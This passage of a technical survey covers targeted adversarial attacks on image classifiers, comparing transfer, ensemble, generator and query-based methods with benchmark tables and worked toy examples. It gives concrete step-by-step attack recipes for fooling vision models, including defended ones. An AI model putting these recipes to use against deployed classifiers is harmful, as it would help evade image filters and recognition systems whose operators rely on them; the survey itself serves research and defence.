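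The same average also helps when the victim is an unknown model and nobody alters the adversarial image. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, explain that random alterations keep the example from overfitting to one surrogate. The version that needs the least computation, called diverse inputs, randomly resizes and pads the image once per iteration. Gu and colleagues report that doing this more often improves transfer by more than it reduces success on the surrogate.

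Averaging over several surrogates guards against variation in the victim more directly. In the ten-number example, suppose the attacker adds a second surrogate with the one opposite weight. The two gradients for that number cancel, so the attack leaves it at 0. Moving the other nine by 0.34 adds 3.06, enough to cross both surrogates' boundaries. The same change also fools any victim that differs only in that weight, and it is smaller than the change κ = 1 required.

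With M surrogates, the attacker can average the probabilities or the losses:

L_prob = −log( (1/M) Σ_m p_t^(m) )

L_loss = −(1/M) Σ_m log p_t^(m)

Suppose two surrogates give "bus" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Under L_prob, the gradient on the second surrogate's raw score for "bus" is about −0.02, so the surrogate that hasn't been fooled has almost no influence on the attack. Under L_loss, the gradient is −0.49. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest run by Google Brain, in which one team found that averaging losses gave better targeted results for a given number of iterations. The logit loss gives the target label's raw score the same gradient on every surrogate, whether or not the example already fools it.

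### Flat regions and mixed features

An example may have a low loss only at one exact point, with much higher values all around it. A victim whose loss is slightly shifted would then probably resist it. Reverse adversarial perturbation, one of more than a hundred attacks reviewed in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, looks for a flat region by minimising the worst loss nearby. In targeted form, this is

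minimise over x′ the maximum of L(x′ + n, t) over all n with ‖n‖_∞ ≤ ρ.

For the ten-number classifier, the worst nudge of size ρ lowers the sum by 10ρ, so requiring success after that nudge is the same as requiring a margin of 10ρ. The two objectives differ only when the loss is curved, as it is in a neural network.

Feature mixing works inside the surrogate. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called features. Clean feature mixup blends the features of the adversarial image with those of an ordinary image u:

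h = (1 − β)·h(x′) + β·h(u), with β chosen at random.

Mixing is simplest at the last layer, where the raw scores mix in the same proportion. Suppose "bus" leads "lynx" by 2 in the adversarial image, and "lynx" leads "bus" by 8 in a real photograph of a lynx. With β = 0.25, the mixture gives 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 8 = −0.5, and "lynx" wins. For "bus" to win, its lead in the adversarial image must exceed about 2.7. The attack must therefore give the target label a large enough lead to outweigh the evidence for other labels in real images. Weng, Luo and Li also remove the strongest component of the clean features before mixing, because they expect it to be the most closely tied to the surrogate. They report better transfer than with the full features.

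### What the extra terms cost

Most of these methods need more computation. Using four surrogates takes four passes per iteration, and averaging over ten alterations on each surrogate takes 40 passes. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) attacks the whole image and a random crop together, which takes two passes, and notes that three competing methods need at least five. But time is often a minor obstacle for an attacker with one image. Zhao and colleagues' 300 iterations took about three seconds per image, so even 40 times as much work would take about two minutes.

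Extra queries are a more serious problem. An attacker who estimates the loss from the victim model's outputs has to submit every altered copy. With ten alterations per candidate, a limit of 5,000 queries allows only 500 candidates. Seeking a larger margin also requires more queries after the first success, and an attacker who sees only the label can't measure the margin.

Terms can also work against each other. The self-universality method rewards similar features in the crop and the whole image, using a similarity score with a maximum value. The logit loss has no maximum and can outweigh the similarity score, which is the paper's explanation for the small gain from combining the two.

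A reliability term sometimes lowers the targeted success rate. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, used random changes of perspective in the untargeted attack but left them out of the targeted one because they sharply reduced its success, even on models whose gradients the attack could use. With these changes, the targeted attack usually still caused an error, but the model chose a label other than the target.

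Zhao and colleagues later tested three techniques and found that only random resizing and padding produced substantial targeted transfer by itself. They ran 300 iterations, whereas earlier targeted attacks had typically stopped at 20 or fewer. Huang's result may be due to too few iterations, or to changes of perspective being harder to withstand than resizing. The first explanation seems likelier, but neither experiment tested the two separately.

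### Ablations from 2025 and 2026

In an ablation, *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) added one term to each of six targeted attacks and kept the rest fixed. The term is based on the observation that different classifiers rely on different parts of an image to recognise the target. The attack divides the image into 16 blocks. In each iteration, it picks nine blocks at random and makes a copy of the image for each, showing only that block. It then tries to force the target label on the whole image and all nine copies.

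The experiments used 1,000 images, an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and 200 iterations. The table gives the average targeted success rate on four victim models, none of which was the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate, without → with the term | VGG-16 surrogate, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% → 36.8% | 0.2% → 10.2% |
| Logit loss | 38.6% → 49.7% | 7.7% → 15.2% |
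| Logits scaled by their margin | 39.9% → 51.3% | 6.8% → 13.4% |
| Suppressing other likely labels | 40.9% → 54.0% | 8.2% → 14.2% |
| Self-universality | 42.2% → 50.7% | 9.6% → 16.0% |
| Clean feature mixup | 60.9% → 69.8% | 17.7% → 26.1% |

The term helped in every case. It also increased the overlap between the models' most important image regions, as intended. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, the surrogate's region covered 64.5% of ResNet-50's, up from 37.8%.

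The gains from different terms are roughly additive. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, moving from the logit loss to feature mixing raised success by 22.3 points, and adding the block term to the logit loss raised it by 11.1. Adding both gains to the logit loss's success rate gives 72.0%, close to the 69.8% measured when the two were combined. Zeng and colleagues gave each attack the same number of iterations, but the block term processes ten images per iteration instead of one, so it used more computation. Some of the gain might disappear if the simpler attacks had the same running time.

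The 2026 transfer benchmark compared objectives using a ResNet-50 surrogate, the same ε and 300 iterations. Its published averages, 37.7% for feature mixing and 14.8% for the logit loss, include success on the surrogate. The averages over the other 12 models, five of them defended, are about 32.4% and 11.2%. These results support Zeng and colleagues' finding that feature mixing helps, but the size of the gap is less certain. The logit attack fooled its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for feature mixing, so some of its failures occurred before transfer. Assuming that only examples that fooled the surrogate could transfer, about 20% of those from the logit attack and 33% of those from feature mixing did.

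The evidence for flat regions is weaker. The benchmark tested reverse adversarial perturbation only as an untargeted attack, where it averaged 49.8% on the same 12 models, compared with 33.1% for a standard attack with momentum. The benchmark's closest targeted result comes from a method that trains the surrogate to have a flatter loss. This method averaged 42.2%, counting the surrogate, but it also changes the surrogate in two other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of flatness.

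## Attacks built on substitute models

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strict form of transfer attack, in which the attacker sends the victim no queries until the image is finished. If the attacker submits only one image, Q is 1, so rate limits and fees hardly matter. However, the attacker learns nothing about the victim while making the image, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks don't guarantee success.

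### One attack from start to finish

To get the cat photograph labeled "bus", the attacker first needs a surrogate, and the easiest choice is a public image classifier that has "bus" among its labels. The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. In an untargeted test with ε = 16/255, Wang and colleagues ran PGD, a basic gradient attack, on an ordinary ResNet-50, and the resulting examples fooled three other classifiers 6.2% of the time on average. When they ran PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead, the examples fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time. That was higher than the 71.9% that the best of their seven attacks reached with the ordinary ResNet-50.

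An attacker can also improve a surrogate by retraining it. DRA, for example, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient for a label points towards images that really look like that label. In the untargeted tests of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a standard attack with momentum succeeded 34.3% of the time on average against seven undefended victims, while DRA succeeded 88.2% of the time.

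Next comes the optimisation. The benchmark in that paper uses ε = 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255 and 300 iterations. A typical iteration, close to the recipe on which Zeng and colleagues build their attacks, goes as follows:

1. Randomly resize and pad the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for "bus" on the surrogate.
3. Blur the gradient slightly, which approximates averaging it over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels.
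4. Add the result to a running total, g ← μg + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, so that one unusual gradient can't reverse the direction of travel. This is the momentum, and μ sets how much of the old direction remains.
5. Move each colour value by 1.6/255 against the sign of g, then clip it to the limit.

Ten steps of 1.6/255 are enough to move a colour value from the original to the edge of the limit. The other 290 steps only rearrange the changes within the limit, and most of the gain in targeted transfer comes from this rearrangement.

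Finally, the attacker rounds the colour values, saves the image and submits it. If the victim model outputs "cat", the attacker can try another surrogate or another random run, but that label gives almost no information about what to change.

### Substitutes trained on the victim's answers

An attacker who has no suitable public model can train one. The best-known method comes from Papernot and colleagues, who published it in 2017. It uses the victim to label the training data, and the victim's top label is enough. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, queries the victim for their labels and trains a substitute F on the pairs. For every input x with victim label y, the attacker then makes a new input

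x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)),

where F_y is the substitute's score for y and λ sets the size of the step. The attacker queries the victim for the labels of the new inputs, adds them to the set and retrains.

The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly. The victim's labels for these inputs help show where the boundary between two labels runs, which labels for random photographs seldom do. But each round doubles the set, so 100 starting inputs become 6,400 after six rounds, and each input takes one query. The attacker makes these queries only once. Spread over 1,000 later attacks, they come to 6.4 per attack, but for a single image they would exceed the 5,000-query limit in many experiments.

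Imitating a victim classifier with a few labels and small images is much easier than imitating one with 1,000 labels. Most later research skips the imitation and uses a ready-made surrogate trained on the same images as the victim.

### Ensembles and longer runs

Papernot's group mainly tried to make the victim classifier give any wrong label. Also in 2017, Liu and colleagues tested whether images altered to get a chosen label from one large image classifier would get the same label from another, and found that they rarely did. They proposed attacking several surrogates at once, averaging the probabilities the surrogates gave the target label.

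The benchmark includes a version of this original ensemble attack, which did poorly in targeted tests. It succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but only 40.4% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.6% on average on four transformer classifiers. The first four models were the surrogates in the untargeted ensemble tests. If they were also the surrogates here, the low rate on VGG-16 may reflect the weakness of averaged probabilities, which give little weight to a surrogate that the attack hasn't yet fooled. An ensemble also can't help much if its members resemble each other more than they resemble the victim.

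For several years, the usual response to targeted attacks that transferred poorly between models was to add components, such as extra classifiers or generators trained for each target label. Zhao and colleagues then showed that much of the problem came from stopping the attacks after too few iterations. With the logit loss, the success rate for one pair of models more than doubled between 20 iterations and 300.

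Some tests still stop early. Wang and colleagues ran their targeted attacks on classifiers for only ten iterations. One attack, AWT, forced the chosen label 13.6% of the time on its own surrogate and never on another model. Another, BFA, succeeded 27.0% of the time on the surrogate and 0.6% on other models. These results are weak evidence about transfer, because most of the examples failed even on the surrogate, where the attacker had full access. The best attack, OPS, reached 100% on the surrogate but averaged 11.7% on other models, so more iterations alone can't make targeted attacks transfer reliably.

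### Why a chosen label is harder to carry over

The cat photograph shows part of the reason. In raw scores, "cat" leads "lynx" by 0.46 and "bus" by 3.4. Suppose an untargeted attack shifts the surrogate's scores by 5 in favour of "lynx", a targeted attack shifts them by 5 in favour of "bus", and the victim starts with the same scores but responds less strongly. The untargeted attack succeeds if 9% of the shift carries over to the victim, but the targeted attack needs 68%. If the attacker continues until the shift towards "bus" reaches 15, 23% is enough, which illustrates why long runs help.

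An untargeted attack can succeed just by weakening the features that make a cat image look like a cat, but a targeted attack has to add features that an unknown model will classify as the chosen label.

According to Zeng and colleagues, forcing a chosen label is difficult partly because different classifiers tend to rely on different parts of an image to recognise that label, even though they tend to rely on the same parts to recognise the true one. In their example, an attack on VGG-16 alters a photograph of a flower crown so that it is classified as "marmoset". VGG-16 relies on the lower part of the crown for that label, while ResNet-50 relies on the lower right of the picture, and the attack fails on ResNet-50.

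They also measured this on 200 images, using the share of the victim's most important region that the surrogate's region covers. For examples built on VGG-16 with cross-entropy, the share was 38.3% for DenseNet-121 and 25.1% for Inception-v3. Their block term, which is meant to place the target in many parts of the image, raised the shares to 63.8% and 50.4%. Success rates rose from 0.5% to 15.1% on DenseNet-121 and from 0.0% to 1.8% on Inception-v3. Coverage therefore can't be sufficient, because VGG-16's region covered half of Inception-v3's, yet Inception-v3 almost never predicted the target label.

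The success rate also depends on the target label. With the logit loss and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rate over four victims was 38.6% for random targets and 25.8% for the labels the classifier ranked least likely. Adding the block term raised the rate for the least likely labels to 36.1%, still below the rate for random targets without it.

### The 2026 benchmark

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026) contains the widest comparison of targeted transfer attacks so far. Its benchmark uses 1,000 photographs, each with a target label fixed in advance, and the settings described above. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, and the victims are seven undefended classifiers and five defended systems.

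The table covers the best methods of each kind, plus the simple logit loss and OPS. Learning to Transform (L2T) searches for the best random alterations of the image as it goes. Everywhere Attack is Zeng and colleagues' block term, and CFM is clean feature mixup. M3D trains a network to produce the changes. SASD-WS retrains the surrogate to have a flatter loss and scales its weights to imitate an ensemble. The first column of numbers is the benchmark's published average over all 13 models, and the other columns are averages calculated from its per-model results.

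| Attack | Published average | Seven undefended victims | Three convolutional victims | Four transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 56.6% | 77.6% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| M3D | 46.8% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 51.3% |
| SASD-WS | 42.2% | 54.2% | 76.0% | 38.0% |
| Everywhere Attack | 41.3% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| CFM | 37.7% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 42.4% |
| OPS | 37.7% | 23.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Logit loss | 14.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% | 10.8% |

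The published averages include the surrogate, so a perfect score on it adds 7.7 points, which matters most for weak attacks. The self-universality method, for example, has a published average of 10.8% but averages only 5.4% on the seven undefended victims. The published averages also include the defended systems, so CFM and OPS tie at 37.7% even though CFM does twice as well on undefended victims.

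The ranking of CFM, M3D and SASD-WS depends on the victim model. M3D and SASD-WS are level on convolutional networks, but M3D is 13 points ahead on transformers. CFM is far behind both on convolutional networks but beats SASD-WS on transformers. SASD-WS appears among the ensemble attacks, and the caption of that table doesn't list the surrogates used. If SASD-WS used the four convolutional models from the untargeted ensemble tests, its 76.0% on convolutional networks was measured on its own surrogates, and only its 38.0% on transformers measures transfer.

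According to the benchmark, comparing attacks of different kinds can mislead because an attacker can combine them. The benchmark runs every iterative attack for 300 iterations, however long an iteration takes, so the ranking could change if all attacks had the same running time.

### Where the benchmark's text and numbers disagree

Among attacks that transform the input, the benchmark's results show no overall advantage for either targeted or untargeted designs, although its text says that targeted designs generally do better. Over the seven undefended victims, the four targeted designs average 23.1% and the five untargeted designs average 33.9%. L2T accounts for all of the difference, since the untargeted designs average 22.9% without it.

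The text also calls Everywhere Attack the state of the art on nearly all models and defences, but L2T matched or beat it on all 13.

The benchmark's results support feature mixing, but not its broader claim that attacks on a network's intermediate features consistently beat attacks on its final scores. Of the three methods it cites as evidence, only CFM, which mixes features, beats the logit loss, by 47.6% to 14.6% on the undefended victims. The other two, FFT and Po+Trip, average only 9.2% and 6.4%.

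L2T's own result also needs re-examining. The benchmark ran five attacks designed for untargeted use in both settings, with ten iterations when any error counted and 300 when the attack had to force the chosen label. These are the averages over the seven undefended victim models.

| Attack | Any error | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |
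| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% |

Four of the attacks lost more than 55 points when they had to force a chosen label, and L2T lost eight. A plausible reason is that L2T keeps adapting its alterations, so it could gain more from 300 iterations than an attack that uses a fixed recipe. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which introduced L2T, argues that the best alteration changes from one iteration to the next. It seems unlikely that the scoring mistakenly counted any error as a success, since L2T scored only 0.2% against a victim that makes many errors of its own. But one run of one method is weak evidence for a lead this large, and other groups should repeat it.

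CFM has better support. Zeng and colleagues also attacked VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a Swin classifier from a ResNet-50 surrogate, using 200 iterations. CFM averaged 53.4% on the three victims in their test and 49.0% in the benchmark, but the self-universality method averaged 32.1% in their test and 4.4% in the benchmark. The two teams may have used different losses or different weights for the same architectures. Either way, the ranking of the weaker methods isn't settled.

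### The defended victims and the OPS row

The five defended systems are an adversarially trained classifier, a classifier with randomised smoothing (which adds noise to the input), and three that try to clean the image before classifying it. HGD uses a trained denoiser, NRP uses a trained purifier, and DiffPure uses an image-generating diffusion model.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
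|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 0.2% | 0.0% | 86.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| M3D | 0.2% | 0.4% | 80.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| SASD-WS | 0.2% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Everywhere Attack | 0.2% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CFM | 0.2% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| OPS | 45.2% | 36.3% | 70.0% | 48.8% | 39.1% |
| AGS, any error counted | 45.3% | 34.0% | 67.1% | 56.7% | 38.0% |

The strong attacks succeed about as often against HGD as against undefended victims. Against the other four defences, every attack in the table except OPS succeeds at most 3.5% of the time. Five attacks have the same 0.2% success rate against adversarial training, which is two images out of 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. The two images may be the same for all five attacks, and perhaps the victim would have given them the target label even without an attack.

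OPS did far better than the rest. Oddly, it forced the chosen label more often on the adversarially trained classifier (45.2% of the time) than on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%). No other strong attack in the table had a higher success rate against the adversarially trained classifier than against the undefended one.

OPS might work well against defences. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, designed it to optimise over randomly altered copies of the image with added noise, which can be up to three times as large as ε. An example that still fools a classifier after such noise might also do so after smoothing or purification. In their tests with a ResNet-18 surrogate, the version that used the most computation caused errors 57.8% of the time against randomised smoothing and 86.4% against NRP, compared with 27.1%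 and 48.2% for BSR. But that version needs 10 × (30 × 30 + 1) = 9,010 gradient calculations per image for only ten iterations. All the success rates they report for image classifiers are also untargeted, so they don't confirm the benchmark's targeted numbers.

A scoring mistake seems the more likely explanation. The benchmark's only success formula counts any wrong label as a success. The adversarially trained classifier makes so many errors that every untargeted attack in the benchmark scored at least 38% against it, including basic ones that hardly transfer. The experimenters can't have used this formula for all the targeted tests, because the other attacks scored near zero, but they may have used it by accident for OPS on the defended systems. The table's last row shows AGS, an unrelated attack from the untargeted tests, and its numbers are very close to those of OPS. The benchmark has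 about a hundred untargeted rows, so one close match could be luck, but the OPS numbers look like untargeted results on all five systems.

Wang and colleagues' targeted test of OPS partly checks the benchmark's results on undefended models. After ten iterations, they measured success rates of 10.6% on ViT-B and 4.4% on Swin-B. The benchmark's figures for similar models after 300 iterations are 13.0% and 24.8%. On the surrogate itself, though, Wang and colleagues measured 100%, while the benchmark's figure is only 84.4% despite the longer run. Until someone reruns OPS and counts only the target label, its results on defended models aren't good evidence that targeted transfer can beat these defences.

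The near-zero results for the other attacks are also limited, because the benchmark's default surrogate is an ordinary classifier and an attacker who suspects adversarial training could choose a surrogate with the same defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a defended surrogate can greatly improve transfer to defended victims, although two of the attacks it tested transferred better from an undefended surrogate on ImageNet. It measured the victim's loss of accuracy, which leaves open whether a defended surrogate would also help make the victim output a chosen label.

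### Generators

The iterative attacks start again for every image. A generator-based attack instead trains a network G once, on many images, and afterwards produces each change in a single pass. Its weights w solve

minimise over w the average of L( Clip(x + G_w(x)), t ),

where the average runs over the training images. Since one set of weights has to work on many images, the generator can't rely on accidents of a single photograph. It has to learn changes that mean "bus" to the surrogate almost regardless of what else is in the picture.

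A generator trained only to make the target the surrogate's top label may still learn quirks of that surrogate. TTP, an early method of this kind, therefore compares the surrogate's full output on the altered images with its output on real images of the target. The later M3D trains against two classifiers. According to its theory, success on an unseen victim depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates and how much models can disagree about the altered images. The generator therefore learns to fool the surrogates while reducing that disagreement. On the benchmark's undefended victims, TTP averaged 36.6% and M3D 61.9%.

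M3D also did slightly better on VGG-16 (89.2%) than on ResNet-50 (88.5%), the benchmark's default surrogate. If M3D did train on ResNet-50, this suggests very little overfitting. By comparison, the self-universality method succeeded 100% of the time on ResNet-50 and 6.2% of the time on VGG-16.

The drawback is the amount of training required. As Zeng and colleagues note, TTP needs a separate generator for every combination of surrogate and target label, so covering all the ImageNet labels on one surrogate takes 1,000 generators. Newer generators take the target label as an input and can handle several, but the network's capacity limits how many. Training a generator makes sense for an attacker who wants many images classified under one label. For one photograph and one label, an iterative attack with a few hundred steps takes much less computation.

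Generators can also be used without a perturbation budget. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to place a secondary object, the "carrier", beside the main subject. They steer the generation with a classifier's gradient until the classifier outputs the target label. Because the attack can put its changes in the carrier, the main subject needs less distortion. The attack transfers better as the carrier becomes more like the target.

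They support this with a lower bound. Imagine an ideal classifier that gives the target a probability γ higher than any other label, and let κ be a limit on the average disagreement (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the ideal classifier and the possible victims. For a victim to choose another label, its probabilities have to differ from the ideal ones by at least γ in total, which requires a disagreement of at least γ²/2. If the average is at most κ, no more than 2κ/γ² of the victims can disagree that much. The share that outputs the target is therefore at least

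1 − 2κ/γ².

With κ = 0.01, a lead of 0.5 guarantees success against 92% of victims, a lead of 0.2 guarantees it against 50%, and a lead of 0.1 guarantees nothing. The bound quantifies how a larger lead protects an attack against differences between models. But nobody can observe the ideal classifier or measure κ, so an attacker can't use the bound to calculate the actual odds of success.

The strongest kind of carrier is also a real example of the target. If an image contains a large cat and a small bus, "bus" describes it poorly but isn't clearly wrong. Without a limit ε, success rates for such images aren't comparable with the others here.

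### From convolutional networks to transformers

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from each patch with information from all the others. Most targeted attacks use convolutional surrogates, and their examples generally do worse on transformers. In the benchmark, the drop from convolutional to transformer victims was 9 points for L2T, 11 for Everywhere Attack, 12 for CFM, 25 for M3D and 38 for SASD-WS.

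Success rates varied widely among the transformers included in these averages. L2T succeeded 41.5% of the time on ViT, the original design, and 93.6% on Visformer, which keeps some convolutional layers. For every attack in the main table, ViT was the hardest undefended model to attack, and Visformer was the easiest of the four transformers. An attacker who knows only that the victim is a transformer therefore can't closely predict the success rate.

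Zeng and colleagues' block term helped most when the surrogate and the attacked model were very different. With the logit loss and a ResNet-50 surrogate, it raised success from 70.0% to 78.5% on DenseNet-121 and more than doubled it on the Swin transformer, from 13.4% to 28.8%. This fits their explanation that different models detect the target in different places.

Attacks can also transfer poorly between convolutional networks. In the same tests, the logit attack from ResNet-50 succeeded only 9.1% of the time on Inception-v3, less often than on Swin. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded no more than 3.6% of the time on any victim. Transfer also depends on how the victim was trained. When Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from an ordinary ResNet-50, with ε = 4/255, the best of seven attacks caused any kind of error only 2.2% of the time.

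A transformer surrogate might narrow the gap, but the benchmark used ViT as a surrogate only in untargeted tests. In those tests, an attack called ATT caused errors 61% to 80% of the time on the four convolutional networks and 68% to 82% of the time on the three other transformers. These ranges overlap so much that the gap looks modest when ViT is the surrogate, at least if any error counts as success.

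## Attacks that use the classifier's scores

A score-based attack uses the victim's scores to raise the target label's score step by step until that label ranks first. Unlike a transfer attack, it needs no surrogate, but every step requires queries to the victim.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let S(x) = log p_t(x), the logarithm of the target label's score. To raise S efficiently, the attacker needs its gradient. The method that takes 301,056 queries for a 224 by 224 colour picture is called finite differences. For input number i, the estimate is

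∂S/∂x_i ≈ [ S(x + σe_i) − S(x − σe_i) ] / (2σ)

Here e_i changes only number i, and σ is the size of the nudge. An attack needs many such gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead nudge all the numbers at once in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n directions u_k, each a list of independent normal random numbers, and computes

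g = (1/n) Σ_k u_k · [ S(x + σu_k) − S(x − σu_k) ] / (2σ).

The estimate g weights each direction by how steeply the score rises along it. For small σ, the average of g over many draws is the true gradient. Each estimate takes 2n queries, whatever the image size. Ilyas and colleagues use p_t, while *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses its logarithm, whose gradient points the same way.

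We can work one step by hand on a toy classifier with three input numbers. Its score for the target is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ plus a constant, and it outputs the target when this score is positive. The score starts at −0.5. The attacker, who doesn't know the weights, draws two directions and uses σ = 0.1.

| Direction u | Score at x + 0.1u | Score at x − 0.1u | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, −1) | −0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | (1, 0.5, −1) |
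| (0.5, −1, 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.9 | 4 | (2, −4, 2) |

The average of the last column is (1.5, −1.75, 0.5). The true gradient is (3, −2, 1), so the sizes are wrong but all three signs are right. If the attacker moves each number by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of its average, the score rises by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, to +0.1, and the classifier outputs the target. The signs would have been (+, +, −) if the attacker had used only the first direction, and the same step would have changed the score by 0.1 × (3 − 2 − 1) = 0.

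The estimate is much noisier for a real image. With d input numbers, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is typically about √(n/(n + d)). For d = 150,528 and 25 directions (50 queries), that is 0.013, so the two are almost at right angles. If all entries of the true gradient were equally large, g would have the right sign for about 50.5% of them, and a signed step would raise the score by about 1% as much as a step along the exact gradient. The estimate is still worthwhile because it uses 6,000 times fewer queries than finite differences. Ilyas and colleagues also give an error bound for NES, but it concerns the estimate's length, which the attack discards when it keeps only the signs.

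Using four times as many directions only doubles the gain from a step, so attackers do better with many rough steps than with a few accurate ones. They can also reduce d by moving each 4 by 4 tile of pixels together, because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. This cuts d from 150,528 to 9,408 and makes the cosine about four times larger, if the gradient is similar within each tile. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, searched only along the main directions in which real images vary.

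Bandits, a later attack, also reuses old information. The gradient usually changes little from one step to the next, so Bandits keeps a running estimate of it and corrects that estimate with two queries at a time.

### Random search

An attacker can also work without the gradient, by trying a change and keeping it if the target label's score rises. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* introduces SimBA, which does this along a fixed set of directions at right angles to each other. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. SimBA picks an unused direction q at random and adds αq to the image, where α is the step size. Suppose the target label is "bus" and its score falls from 0.020 to 0.019. SimBA then tries subtracting αq instead, and keeps that change if the score rises, say to 0.022. If neither change raises the score, it drops the direction.

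Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the L2 distance after T accepted steps is α√T if nothing is clipped. With α = 0.2, the attack reaches a distance of 4 after 400 accepted steps and 12 after 3,600. A smaller α lets the attacker take more steps within the same distance but requires more queries.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns that cover the whole image. On a sample of ImageNet photographs, 98% of these patterns lowered the true label's score when SimBA added or subtracted them, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes. The targeted tests attacked a ResNet-50 classifier using 1,000 photographs with random target labels.

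| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98.7% | 20,614 | 11.39 |
| SimBA | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |

SimBA-DCT had a lower median than SimBA, 4,854 queries against 7,038, but a few images that needed very many queries pushed its average above SimBA's. It also failed on some images, probably because it searched only the smoother patterns. These tests set no limit on distance, so an attack counted as a success if it reached the label, even if the change was larger than a given ε.

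The Square Attack works within a fixed limit from the start. Its L-infinity version first covers the image with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, in which each colour value is ε above or below the original. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random square in the image.
2. For each of the three colours, choose +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square.
3. Query the victim, and keep the new square only if the loss falls.

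The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at about 30 by 30 pixels in the targeted tests on 299 by 299 pictures. Every candidate uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, and a later square can overwrite an earlier one. SimBA can't undo a step, so it stops making progress once it reaches the distance limit.

Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter covers a small patch of the image at a time. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 different 3 by 3 patches, while a 3 by 12 rectangle of the same area contains only 10, so a square can fully affect more filter positions. An ablation in *Square Attack* supports this. The untargeted attack took 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel.

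The next table gives results for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 (12.75/255), random target labels and a limit of 100,000 queries. SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient, and Parsimonious searches over blocks set to +ε or −ε.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 98.9% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
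| Parsimonious | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

The SignHunter row comes from only 100 images, so its success rate can't be distinguished from 100%. The differences in the number of queries are more convincing, although most of the competitors' figures come from another paper.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, notes that they can succeed with a few dozen queries. That is true when any wrong label counts as success. On Inception-v3, the untargeted Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries, but forcing a random label at the same ε took 2,859, about 120 times as many. Tightening the limit to ε = 4/255 raised the untargeted median from 24 to 391.

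A margin loss, which compares the target with the highest-scoring other label, worked poorly in the targeted Square Attack. The paper suggests that with 1,000 labels, the highest-scoring other label keeps changing, so successive steps tend to cancel out. Cross-entropy worked better, even though it often does worse than other losses in transfer attacks. Its fading gradient can't affect random search, which only checks whether the loss has fallen. For the same reason, ranking candidates by p_t or by log p_t gives identical decisions.

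The Square Attack's random choices made little difference on ResNet-50. In ten untargeted runs with different random seeds, its failure rate stayed at 0.0% and its average number of queries varied by only about 2 around 72. Results varied more on a robust MNIST classifier, where the standard deviation of the accuracy remaining after the attack was 1.4 percentage points. No similar repeat exists for the targeted test, where chance can affect the results more because the search is longer.

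### Where gradient estimates fail

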